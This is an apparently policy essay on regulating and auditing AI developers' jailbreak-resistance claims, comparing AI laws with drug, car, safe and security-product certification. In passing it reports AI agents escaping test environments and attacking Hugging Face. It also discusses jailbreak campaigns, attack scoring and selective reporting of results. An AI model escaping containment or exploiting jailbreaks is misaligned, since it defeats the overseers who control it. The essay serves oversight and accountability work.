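The law prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead the public about whether it follows its own framework. Both bans exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. A large developer faces the same penalty for failing to follow its framework, so a company that sets a clear condition for release can be sued for ignoring it. Unfortunately, this also gives companies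 a reason to write vague conditions.

Amendments added the good-faith exemption to the bill and cut its maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is very similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The provisions on transparency reports, outside evaluators and false statements in New York State Senate's *S. 8828* match California's almost word for word. New York is stricter in a few places. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for violations after the first. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement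 with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before they operate in the state, but the statement covers matters such as ownership and contacts, not test results. New York's legislature also cut the penalties, which were originally $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act.

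Both laws are an imperfect fit for jailbreak results. They define catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A theft in which someone directs a jailbroken model step by step through a company's network would probably fall outside this definition. The first ban might therefore not cover a false claim about resistance to that kind of misuse, unless the claim also misled people about the developer's compliance with its framework.

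Under these reporting rules, a jailbreak is not a critical safety incident unless serious harm follows. A developer that learns of a universal jailbreak a month after release therefore has no duty to tell the state, and it must publish a new report only when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Continuous testing is one of the main reasons to rely on developers, but the laws mostly let them choose whether to publish later results.

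### Whether the threat of a lawsuit deters false figures

New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force. In California, the closest thing to enforcement is the suit that Attorney General Rob Bonta filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face hack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by describing its test environments as secure and closely monitored, that it broke its own internal policies, and that it admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

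The complaint's title page cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. According to Pho, the state had said that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since published detailed technical and independent reports. The allegations concern containment during testing, so they do not settle how a court would treat a misleading jailbreak figure.

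The suit still slightly strengthens the case for disclosure. Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits, which could cost far more than a $1 million penalty. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the leading companies it is negligible. SB 53 also protects employees who assess serious risks and report violations to the Attorney General. That protection could deter companies more than the penalty does, because several employees would normally know if their company had invented a test result.

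Developers probably rarely invent results, though. They can much more easily choose a flattering test and describe it accurately. An attack success rate based on single attempts can be true even if persistent attackers would break most tasks. The main text of Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 left out that the bounty's attackers had faced a stand-in model, but the system card disclosed it. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that the shorter account was materially misleading and unreasonable. Liability for false statements makes it safer to assume that a published number is real, but it does much less to ensure that the number measures what readers care about.

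OpenAI's own proposal for SB 53 also goes beyond disclosure. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August 2026 the company asked the state to require monitoring for serious incidents during model training and evaluation, and stronger security throughout development. Better rules on published statements would not have contained the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

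### How American car makers certify their own cars

Altman and Pachocki's comparison with cars suits this position better than they may have intended, because American car makers certify their own products. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, no authority approves a car before it goes on sale. (In Europe, one does.)

The system starts from written standards, which the Act requires to be practicable, meet a safety need and use objective terms. In one test under Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 208, which covers protecting people in a crash, a car runs head-on into a rigid barrier at up to 35 miles per hour, with belted dummies the size of an average man in the front seats. Testers compute a head injury score from the acceleration of each dummy's head over at most 15 milliseconds. The score may not exceed 700, and the dummy's chest may not compress by more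 than 63 millimetres.

The maker then certifies, on a label fixed to the car, that the car meets every applicable standard. The maker may rely on its own simulations or tests instead of running the official test. But it may not issue the certificate if, using reasonable care, it has reason to know the certificate is false or misleading.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys a sample of new cars from dealers and pays laboratories to run the official tests. If a car fails, the agency asks the maker to justify having certified that it meets the standards, and can order a recall if the maker does not start one. A maker that finds a safety defect or a breach of a standard has five working days to notify NHTSA, and must then repair the cars, replace them or refund the owners. A car can have a safety defect and still meet every standard, so passing the tests does not protect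 the maker from a recall.

The fines are also heavier than SB 53's. In 2015 Congress set the maximum at $21,000 per violation, with each car counting as a separate violation, and $105 million for a related series of violations. These limits have since been raised for inflation.

### What the comparison with cars supports

California's SB 53 requires something like the car maker's certificate, and its exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith resembles the car maker's duty of reasonable care. But the law sets no standard for the certificate to refer to and creates no agency to buy and test the product.

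Adding the testing agency would be fairly easy. Anyone can pay for access to a released model, and Franco's automated attacks on Fable 5 showed that an outsider can test one on a large scale without the developer's help. Repairs are also simpler than for cars, whose owners may ignore a recall notice for years. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can install a new classifier for everyone at once. That advantage disappears if the developer has let people download the model, because it cannot take back their copies.

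The main difficulty is the standard. In 1972 a federal appeals court, in *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation*, sent back a rule on automatic crash protection because the government had not specified the test dummy precisely enough. The court held that an objective test must give identical results under identical conditions, and that compliance must depend on instrument readings rather than human opinion. Jailbreak tests fall far short of that standard. Franco's success rates for Fable 5 changed several-fold depending on how many AI judges had to agree. Skilled attackers also try different ideas on the same model and learn from each other.

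A regulator could make the test more repeatable by fixing a list of attacks, but the list would soon lose much of its value, because a published jailbreak is no longer a fair model of an attacker once developers have trained their classifiers to block it. Car crash tests avoid this problem because a concrete barrier is still a fair model of a hard crash after every car maker has designed for it. Fable 5 would easily have passed a standard made of the fixed tricks that Franco tried, and that standard would have missed most of the weakness that Franco's adaptive attacks found.

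Checks after sale also work better for cars than for AI. A bad brake design usually causes separate accidents, so the agency can order a recall before most of the cars have crashed. Some of the harms that AI developers test for, such as a biological attack, are rare and very large, and waiting for the first one before ordering a recall would allow too much damage.

Supporters can reply that somebody could write the missing standards. Car regulators started with imperfect ones. Congress passed the 1966 Act in September and required the first standards by 31 January 1967, based on whatever standards already existed. An early standard for jailbreak tests could specify the kinds of tasks, the attackers' skill and access, the hours they get, the grading rules and the highest acceptable success rate. It could be better than letting each company choose all of these, even if it did not give identical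 results every time. The jailbreak severity scale that Anthropic and other companies are drafting would supply one part. The Business Software Alliance complains that standards are still developing, but that is a reason to finish them as well as a reason to wait.

This reply seems right about most of the test. A rule on hours, access and grading would remove much of the freedom that makes current figures so hard to compare, and developers could still run the tests themselves. But the attacks and exact tasks would have to stay secret and change often, or developers would train against them. Self-certification would no longer be enough for that part of the test, because someone other than the developer would have to keep the attacks and tasks, and probably run them too.

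## The case for accepting developers' data and auditing it

Supporters of auditing would have the developer pay for and run its own jailbreak tests, because it has the best access to the model. An authority or auditor would see the test plan, the raw records and the failures as well as the published figure, and could reject the whole file if the records didn't support that figure.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for accepting developers' data and auditing it. It argues that publication is not enough, because many details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. It proposes that private auditors get deep access to non-public information, check a developer's claims against it and publish their conclusions. The paper has 48 authors, who do not all endorse every claim in it. Some work for organisations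 that evaluate AI models and could expect business from such a system.

How reliable an auditor's conclusions are depends on what the auditor has access to, so the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels. The cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Duration and cost | What the auditor gets | What the audit can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of the model, with classifiers on or off; the company's written statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; basic failures of safeguards | Any deliberate concealment |
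| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | The model with any safeguard removed; samples of logs; decision records; staff interviews | Cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice | Undisclosed systems; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | Everything about the models, including training data; internal messages about safety | Most concealment | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
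| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; inspections of buildings and hardware at short notice | Deliberate deception, even small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to cheat |

Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the peak of current practice. They recommend it as a minimum for all frontier developers, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

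For a jailbreak figure, the step from level 1 to level 2 matters most. A level 1 auditor can probe the model but largely accepts the company's statements without checking them, so the auditor couldn't distinguish the result of a single campaign from the best result of six. A level 2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, reads the logs, and checks that the audited model is the one customers get. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected the methods for level 2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible.

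A private auditor can publish an unfavorable opinion but cannot keep a product off the market, which only a government authority can do. American drug regulation combines auditing with that power.

### How the United States reviews a new medicine

Manufacturers design, pay for and run nearly all the trials behind the medicines that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves. The agency sets the conditions under which it will accept the results.

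These conditions apply before the first patient takes the drug. The company must send the FDA its plan for the first human trial and wait 30 days, during which the agency can stop it. For the large trials meant to prove the drug works, the company can ask the FDA for a written agreement on the design, size and planned analysis. Once the trial begins, the FDA can depart from the agreement only if the company consents or a substantial scientific issue about safety or effectiveness emerges. The agreement therefore prevents the company from quietly changing what counts as success and makes it hard for the agency to do so.

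A 2007 law also requires companies to register most trials after the earliest phase on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. The entry names the main outcome the trial will measure, and results are generally due a year after the company finishes collecting data on that outcome. But a registry needs enforcement to work well. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials with results due and found that only 41% had reported them on time.

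A drug company's application for FDA approval must cover all its clinical studies of the drug, including the ones that went badly, and any other relevant information from any source. It contains data on each patient as well as the averages. FDA statisticians use these data to run their own analysis, and can check, for example, whether the company's conclusion still holds if they change how they account for patients who dropped out.

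The FDA also checks that the data are real. Its inspectors visit some of the clinics and compare patients' medical records with what the company submitted. For laboratory and animal studies, the FDA wrote rules on good laboratory practice in 1978, after a scandal over fabricated data. A laboratory needs a written protocol for each study and a quality assurance unit independent of the people running the study. The laboratory must also keep the raw data and, for longer studies, samples of each batch of the substance tested, so that someone can later determine what the animals received.

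If the FDA finds a pattern of untrue statements or other misconduct that casts serious doubt on a company's data, it can apply its 1991 Application Integrity Policy. It then stops the scientific review of the affected applications until it is satisfied that the data are valid, and expects the company to find and correct the cause of the problem. In 2009 the agency did this to applications that relied on data from a plant in India owned by the drug maker Ranbaxy. The FDA does not have to show that a medicine is dangerous before it stops a review, but under California's SB 53 the state has to go to court and prove that a developer's statement was false or misleading.

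This system can still fail. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) write in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting AI tests, that Merck purposely obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

### Antidepressant trials as published and as filed

Because the FDA receives the complete file, researchers can measure how much the published record leaves out. Turner and colleagues did this in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008). They obtained the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants it had approved between 1987 and 2004, which covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients. Then they searched for each trial in the medical journals and compared the published account of its main outcome with the FDA's.

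| The FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | (not applicable) | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The journals contained 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared positive. In the FDA's files, 51% of trials were positive. The drugs' average advantage over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so publication inflated it by about a third.

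This could happen without anyone inventing data. Twenty-two of the unfavourable trials were never published, and another 11 were published as successes, with analyses that seem to have departed from those planned in advance. Turner and colleagues could not tell how much of the selection was due to the companies and how much to journals that rejected dull results. In the complete data, each of the 12 drugs still beat placebo.

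In 2022, Turner and colleagues published a follow-up on four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported 7 of the 15 unfavourable trials, a much larger share than before, and the registry may have helped.

Selective reporting could mislead more in jailbreak testing than in drug trials. Leaving out a negative trial shifts the average result, though the drug may still work, whereas leaving out a campaign in which attackers found a universal jailbreak would make the statement that testers found none false. Developers do report some unfavourable results in their system cards. Anthropic, for example, reported UK AISI's partial success against Fable 5. Nobody can say how typical that is, because no authority has published complete test files to compare with the system cards.

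### The European Union's Code of Practice

The closest thing to a medicines file in AI law is the model report that developers send to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations carries this risk. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta has not signed, but the Act still binds it.

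The Code's safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires developers to test their safeguards "under adversarial pressure", with jailbreaking as one of its examples, and at least state-of-the-art techniques. The more a developer relies on a safeguard to call its model acceptable, the more thoroughly it must test it. The model report must then include:

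- the reasons why the risk is acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
- all test results relevant to the risk, with the tasks, the scoring and the methods used to draw out the model's abilities;
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks;
- the access and resources that internal and outside testers had, and any available reports by the outside testers.

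This is much more than SB 53 requires, and the AI Office receives it without redactions unless national security law requires them. The developer must also update the report when something seriously undermines its reasoning. A newly discovered universal jailbreak would presumably count, whereas in California the developer would not have to disclose it until serious harm followed.

The Code requires developers to use outside evaluators, with two exceptions. The first applies if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second applies if the developer searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is understandable in a young field, but it means a shortage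 of testers never has to delay a release.

The main difference from medicines is timing. A developer files the report by the time it puts the model on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office has an interim version and believes the developer is acting in good faith. Nobody has to approve the report before the model is released. The developer also writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so although the report resembles an FDA file, the rules are closer to those for American cars.

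Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to check such a file. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the information it received on request is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission can demand any access the developer's own employees have, including to the source code and the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and can have the developer switch off logging so that the developer cannot watch the tests. In an urgent case it can keep a model off the market on first evidence of an infringement. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, fines go up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, far above the maximum under SB 53.

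The Commission has used these powers cautiously. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, some of them about outside evaluations of models. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing their replies. Those cases concern agents that escaped from test environments, so they would not show whether the Commission is willing to reject a weak jailbreak test.

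It may also have too few staff. The evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had asked for 100 staff in the AI safety unit.

### The White House accord

The American version is newer and much less developed. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that describes four layers of control. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, a company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again, and a committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

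The White House added dates on 3 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to have the board committee meet by then.

Even an internal audit team would be a change for some developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies and gave seven of them zero for internal audit.

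But the accord is voluntary, contains no penalties, and isn't supervised by any federal agency. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord also does not specify what the auditors must test or who they should be. An auditor hired by the end of December could spend the first year examining how well a company monitors its own agents, without reading any jailbreak transcripts. A company could also receive a damning report and release the model anyway. The accord is useful because it gives these companies an auditor, but it does not yet provide a file of test results to audit or give anyone the power to reject one.

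### A jailbreak dossier on the medicines model

Most of what the FDA asks for has a direct equivalent in jailbreak testing.

| Medicines | Jailbreak tests |
|---|---|
| The company fixes and registers the trial plan in advance | The developer files the tasks, the attackers' access, the grading rules, the stopping rule and the highest acceptable success rate before the attacks start |
| The application covers every trial | The dossier lists every campaign, including abandoned ones and those against a stand-in model |
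| The FDA receives data on each patient | The auditor receives complete transcripts with each judge's verdict |
| The laboratory keeps samples of the substance tested | The developer records the exact model, classifiers and settings, and keeps a working copy |
| The FDA reanalyses the data and inspects sites | The auditor regrades a random sample and re-runs some of the attacks |
| The FDA stops reviewing unreliable applications | The auditor rejects the file, and the release waits |

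The list of campaigns matters for the same reason as the list of trials. Suppose a model's safeguards are weak enough that each campaign has an 80% chance of producing a universal jailbreak. A company that runs one campaign has a 20% chance of a clean result. If it runs five independent campaigns and may publish whichever it likes, the chance that at least one is clean rises to 67% (1 − 0.8^5). The published report would be accurate in every detail, but an auditor with a list of all five campaigns would see the failures.

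A developer could also end a campaign early because the attackers seem close to succeeding. A stopping rule set in advance prevents this. For example, the rule might end the campaign after 1,000 hours of attacks, or sooner if someone gets answers to every question on the list.

Developers attack their models throughout development, fix the weaknesses they find and attack again. Registering every attempt would be pointless. In medicines regulation, companies use small early trials to learn and large later ones to confirm. An AI developer could likewise explore freely and register only the final campaign of attacks, against the version it intends to sell. It would still include the earlier campaigns on the list and note what it changed after each one.

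The working copy is necessary because developers can change their classifiers within days, so an auditor a month later could be testing a different product. The copy would also make a stand-in, such as the one in Fable 5's public bounty, hard to overlook.

An auditor can check the grading with fairly little work. Suppose the developer's judge has marked 10,000 answers as harmless and is wrong about 1% of them. An auditor who rereads 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^300). With the five samples that the EU's Code requires, the chance is about 5%, so a reader can learn from them what a test looks like but can't verify its result. Rereading is much less likely to find a single harmful answer hidden among the 10,000, since a sample of 300 would include it only 3% of the time. To discover that something was missing, the auditor would need the developer's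 server logs or an employee willing to talk.

This audit could be better than the FDA's in one respect, because an auditor with the working copy can rerun a recorded attack in minutes, while the FDA can reanalyse a trial but can hardly repeat it. Since the model's answers vary between runs, the auditor would compare success rates over many runs rather than expect identical transcripts.

STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues developed in consultation with 23 experts, already covers part of the dossier. It applies to tests of what a model knows about chemistry and biology. A company that follows it reports the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs and the uncertainty of the result. If a model graded the answers, the company describes how and reports whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other graders. The company also reports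 what result would have disproved its conclusion, whether it registered this beforehand, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement among them.

These items carry over to jailbreak tests almost unchanged, and the last two would be especially informative when a company is under pressure to launch. But McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM for fixed sets of questions and treat red-teaming as a different kind of test. A version for jailbreak tests would need to require developers to describe the attackers' skill, hours and tools. STREAM's checklist also has no item for tests that the developer ran but didn't report, which was the main problem with the antidepressants. And it covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer can satisfy it by fully describing a poor test.

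Audits have a related weakness. An auditor can reject a dossier if it shows that the attackers were inexperienced or had too little time, but can't tell from the transcripts what better attackers would have found. Brundage and colleagues address this by having the auditor do extensive red-teaming at level 2, which goes beyond checking the developer's data.

### Cost, secrecy and speed

Cost is the weakest objection to auditing large developers. The estimate for a level 2 audit starts at about the maximum penalty under SB 53, which a large developer can easily afford. Drug makers paid the FDA about $4.3 million for each application with clinical data in fiscal year 2025, on top of the cost of the trials. Qualified people are harder to find than money, and developers, auditors and governments could all hire the same specialists.

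Secrecy is a more serious problem because a complete dossier contains trade secrets and, worse, working jailbreaks. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or through secure systems that let them run tests without removing any material. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried one such system, though only on small models not in commercial use. STREAM lets developers leave dangerous details out of the public report if an independent body sees them and adds its own statement.

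*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for research papers that would also suit release decisions. If authors publish the materials behind a safety claim, the claim can be given full weight. If publication would be dangerous, they show the materials to reviewers in confidence, and the claim is given somewhat less weight. If they can't do even that, they may mention the result but may not use it to argue that a model is safe to release. For a claim about resistance to jailbreaks, the materials include the attacks, the grading rules and the exact version of the model. Applied to release decisions, this rule would let developers keep their materials secret, but the results would then count for little as evidence for approval.

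The public would still depend on the auditor's summary, which can convey very little. CAISI's reported verdict on Fable 5's safeguards, for example, reached the public as two words of praise relayed by Anthropic. The FDA protects trade secrets but still publishes long reviews of the medicines it approves, and Turner and colleagues could not have done their study without them. An AI auditor could publish the number of campaigns, the hours spent, the success rates and the reasons for its decision while withholding the attacks.

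The hardest objection to answer is that review takes too long. The FDA aims to finish a standard review in ten months and an urgent one in six, and a leading AI model may have a successor by then. Even a level 2 audit takes months. Brundage and colleagues propose auditing slow-changing things, such as how a company makes decisions, once or twice a year. They also propose reviewing each release separately and monitoring the product automatically in between. Each audit finding would state the conditions under which it holds and would lapse when those conditions change.

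Safeguards also need to change faster than any auditor can approve them. Under FDA rules, a drug maker that learns of a new danger can strengthen the warning on its label as soon as it notifies the agency, which reviews the change afterwards. A developer could likewise tighten a classifier at once and file the details later, but would need approval before loosening one. Tightening and loosening are harder to separate for AI, because retraining a classifier to stop one attack can make it miss another. Re-running the recorded attacks after each change, which a program could do overnight, would catch some of these regressions.

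The remaining stage is the release itself, when a delay hurts the developer most. The EU's Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests of a model, and an auditor who already knew the company's systems could probably check the final test campaign in the same month. UK AISI was still modifying an attack on Fable 5 when the model went on sale, and a month would have let it finish.

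## The case for tests run by someone other than the developer

An auditor can reject a jailbreak test because the attackers were too few or too inexperienced, but someone still has to run a better one. Supporters of independent testing want an authority or an approved laboratory to run the test used to decide whether a model goes on sale. The developer could still run any tests it liked beforehand, but the decision would not be based on those results.

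The argument for outside testing starts with the fact that much of the harm from weak safeguards falls on people who never bought the product, such as the patients of a hospital that someone attacks using a jailbroken model. The developer gains when its model passes a safety test but bears only part of the harm if the result is wrong. Customers are unlikely to correct this by paying more for better safeguards, as they would for a better safe, because the safeguards restrain the customers themselves, who mostly notice them when they block something harmless. The classifier that allowed Fable 5 to return caused more false alarms in ordinary coding, so a rival with weaker safeguards would have looked like the better product to many programmers.

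### Proposals for compulsory testing

Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027, asked the Government Accountability Office for the covert tests in which four chatbots helped to plan attacks. In response to the results, she promised an early hearing and possible mandatory pre-release testing, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026). In NHPR's *Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities* (2026), she said that a company should not be able to release a new model until it is clear that its safeguards would prevent such misuse. She did not say who would run the tests or what result would be enough.

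The most specific American proposal is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to powerful models before releasing them, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

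Other legislators would divide the testing differently. Under Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write standards, and the government and third parties would continuously test models against them. A committee aide told Roll Call that weapons tests might need national security expertise, while an outside firm might be better at testing whether agents deceive their operators (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Senator John Hickenlooper also wants to require third-party evaluations, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

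In September, a third group of senators, led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, was negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and let developers challenge the decision in federal court. They had not agreed on who should run the tests, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

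Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes "release gate regulation", which would develop in stages. Companies would first share their own test results. Independent bodies such as government AI institutes would then run tests too, and eventually regulators could use those independent results to decide whether to authorise a release. If a model did poorly, the regulator could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

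In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine whether American courts would accept a licensing requirement for AI models, using the regulators of aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors as examples. They think courts probably would, even if the constitutional right to free speech covers AI models, but Congress would first have to pass a law giving an agency the power to require licences. However, licensing does not guarantee independent testing. The FDA can refuse to approve a medicine, but the manufacturers run the trials.

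### How laboratories certify security products

The closest existing model for independent tests of resistance to attack is the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating products such as firewalls, bank cards and passport chips. About 30 countries recognise one another's certificates, at least for the less demanding evaluations.

The maker first writes a security target, which states what the product protects, which threats it must withstand and under what conditions. It then hires a licensed laboratory, which studies the design documents, repeats a sample of the maker's tests, looks for weaknesses and attacks the product. A certification body, usually a government agency, oversees the work, reviews the laboratory's report and decides whether to certify that exact version and configuration. In the United States the NSA manages this programme, so it already has some experience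 of the role that Gottheimer and Lawler would give it.

The maker chooses the laboratory and pays it. The certification body therefore has to be willing to reject a friendly report.

A Common Criteria laboratory estimates how much an attacker would need to break into a product, rather than reporting an attack success rate. It does this because skilled people with enough time and money can break into most products. Evaluators call this estimate the attack potential and calculate it by adding points for five factors. The points used below come from version 3.1 of the evaluation manual. In an invented example, a security specialist spends three weeks finding a universal jailbreak for computer security tasks, working from public information. She writes her own attacking program and uses several dozen accounts, because the developer keeps closing them. Later she posts the jailbreak online, and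 somebody without her skills copies it.

| Factor | Range of points | The specialist | The copier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (a day or less) to 19 (over six months) | Three weeks: 4 | One evening: 0 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (experts in several fields) | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (known to a few insiders) | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Access to the product | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | Dozens of accounts over weeks: 4 | One account: 1 |
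| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several purpose-built kinds) | Her own attacking program: 4 | A web browser: 0 |
| Total | | 18 | 1 |

Under the manual, an attack that scores up to 9 points in total needs only "basic" potential, 10 to 13 is "enhanced-basic", 14 to 19 is "moderate", 20 to 24 is "high", and 25 or more is beyond high. Because the specialist's jailbreak scores 18, the model could still be certified against enhanced-basic attackers but not against moderate ones. Makers of bank cards and passport chips usually aim for the top level, which requires every workable attack to score at least 25.

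With this scale, testers can have more access than real attackers without making the product look weaker than it is, because a laboratory can read the design documents and still score an attack by what an outsider would need. If the specialist's jailbreak had required details of the classifier that only one team at the developer knew, it would have scored 7 more points, for a total of 25. An approved laboratory could therefore use much of the inside knowledge that makes developers good testers of their own models.

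Some of the scoring is subjective. Another evaluator might rate the specialist "proficient" (3 points) rather than "expert" (6 points), though the total of 15 would stay in the same band.

The score for repeating a known attack is a bigger problem. Attacking a chip usually takes skill and laboratory equipment even when the method is public, whereas a jailbreak may be text that anyone can paste. Smart card evaluators separately score the discovery of an attack and its later use, and evaluators of AI models would have to do the same. The points also don't measure what the attacker gains. A jailbreak for one harmless task can take as much work as one that gives access to a whole domain, so a regulator would also need to consider breadth and uplift.

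### Burglary ratings for safes

The safe industry has a simpler measure of effort. UL, an American testing organisation formerly called Underwriters Laboratories, has its own staff attack a safe for a set time. A safe earns the rating TL-15 if its door holds out for 15 minutes against hand tools, drills and similar equipment. For TL-30 the attackers get 30 minutes and may add power saws and cutting wheels, and for TRTL-30 they may also use torches. They study the design drawings first. The clock runs only while they are working on the safe, so pauses to plan or change a drill bit don't count. The safe fails if they open the door or cut a hole of six square inches through it.

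A safe's TL-30 rating gives the owner and the insurer an idea of how long the alarm and the guards have to respond to a break-in, and nobody takes it to mean that burglars cannot get in.

UK AISI already reports something similar. According to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025), the institute tested more than 30 models and found that all could still be jailbroken, but that its testers needed 40 times longer to do so than two years before. The increase in time is more useful to know than the fact that testers broke every model. To turn it into a rating, the institute would have to hold the testers' skills, tools and prior knowledge constant, as UL does. This is harder with jailbreaks because testers who have just broken one model have an advantage on the next.

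A burglar also has to stand in front of the safe, where a guard can catch him, but someone looking for a jailbreak can spread the work over months and many accounts. A rating of 30 hours would mean little unless the developer's monitoring usually detected attackers within that time, so the laboratory would need to test the monitoring too.

### European cars and American toys

In both of these systems, outside testing is compulsory but the manufacturer stays close to it.

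A new type of car needs approval from a national authority before it can be sold in the European Union. A designated technical service, often a private company, runs the tests or watches the manufacturer run them. Approval in one country is valid in all the others. Manufacturers can choose where to apply and which service to pay, so authorities and testing companies have a reason to avoid being known as the strictest.

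The diesel emissions scandal of 2015 showed that a car could pass the approval test and perform far worse on the road. The EU kept approval before sale and added checks afterwards. Since September 2017, new types of car have had to pass an emissions test on the road as well as one in the laboratory. Since September 2020, a regulation has required each country to check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered there in the previous year. The European Commission can now test vehicles itself, order recalls across the EU and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle. The regulation also tightened supervision of the technical services.

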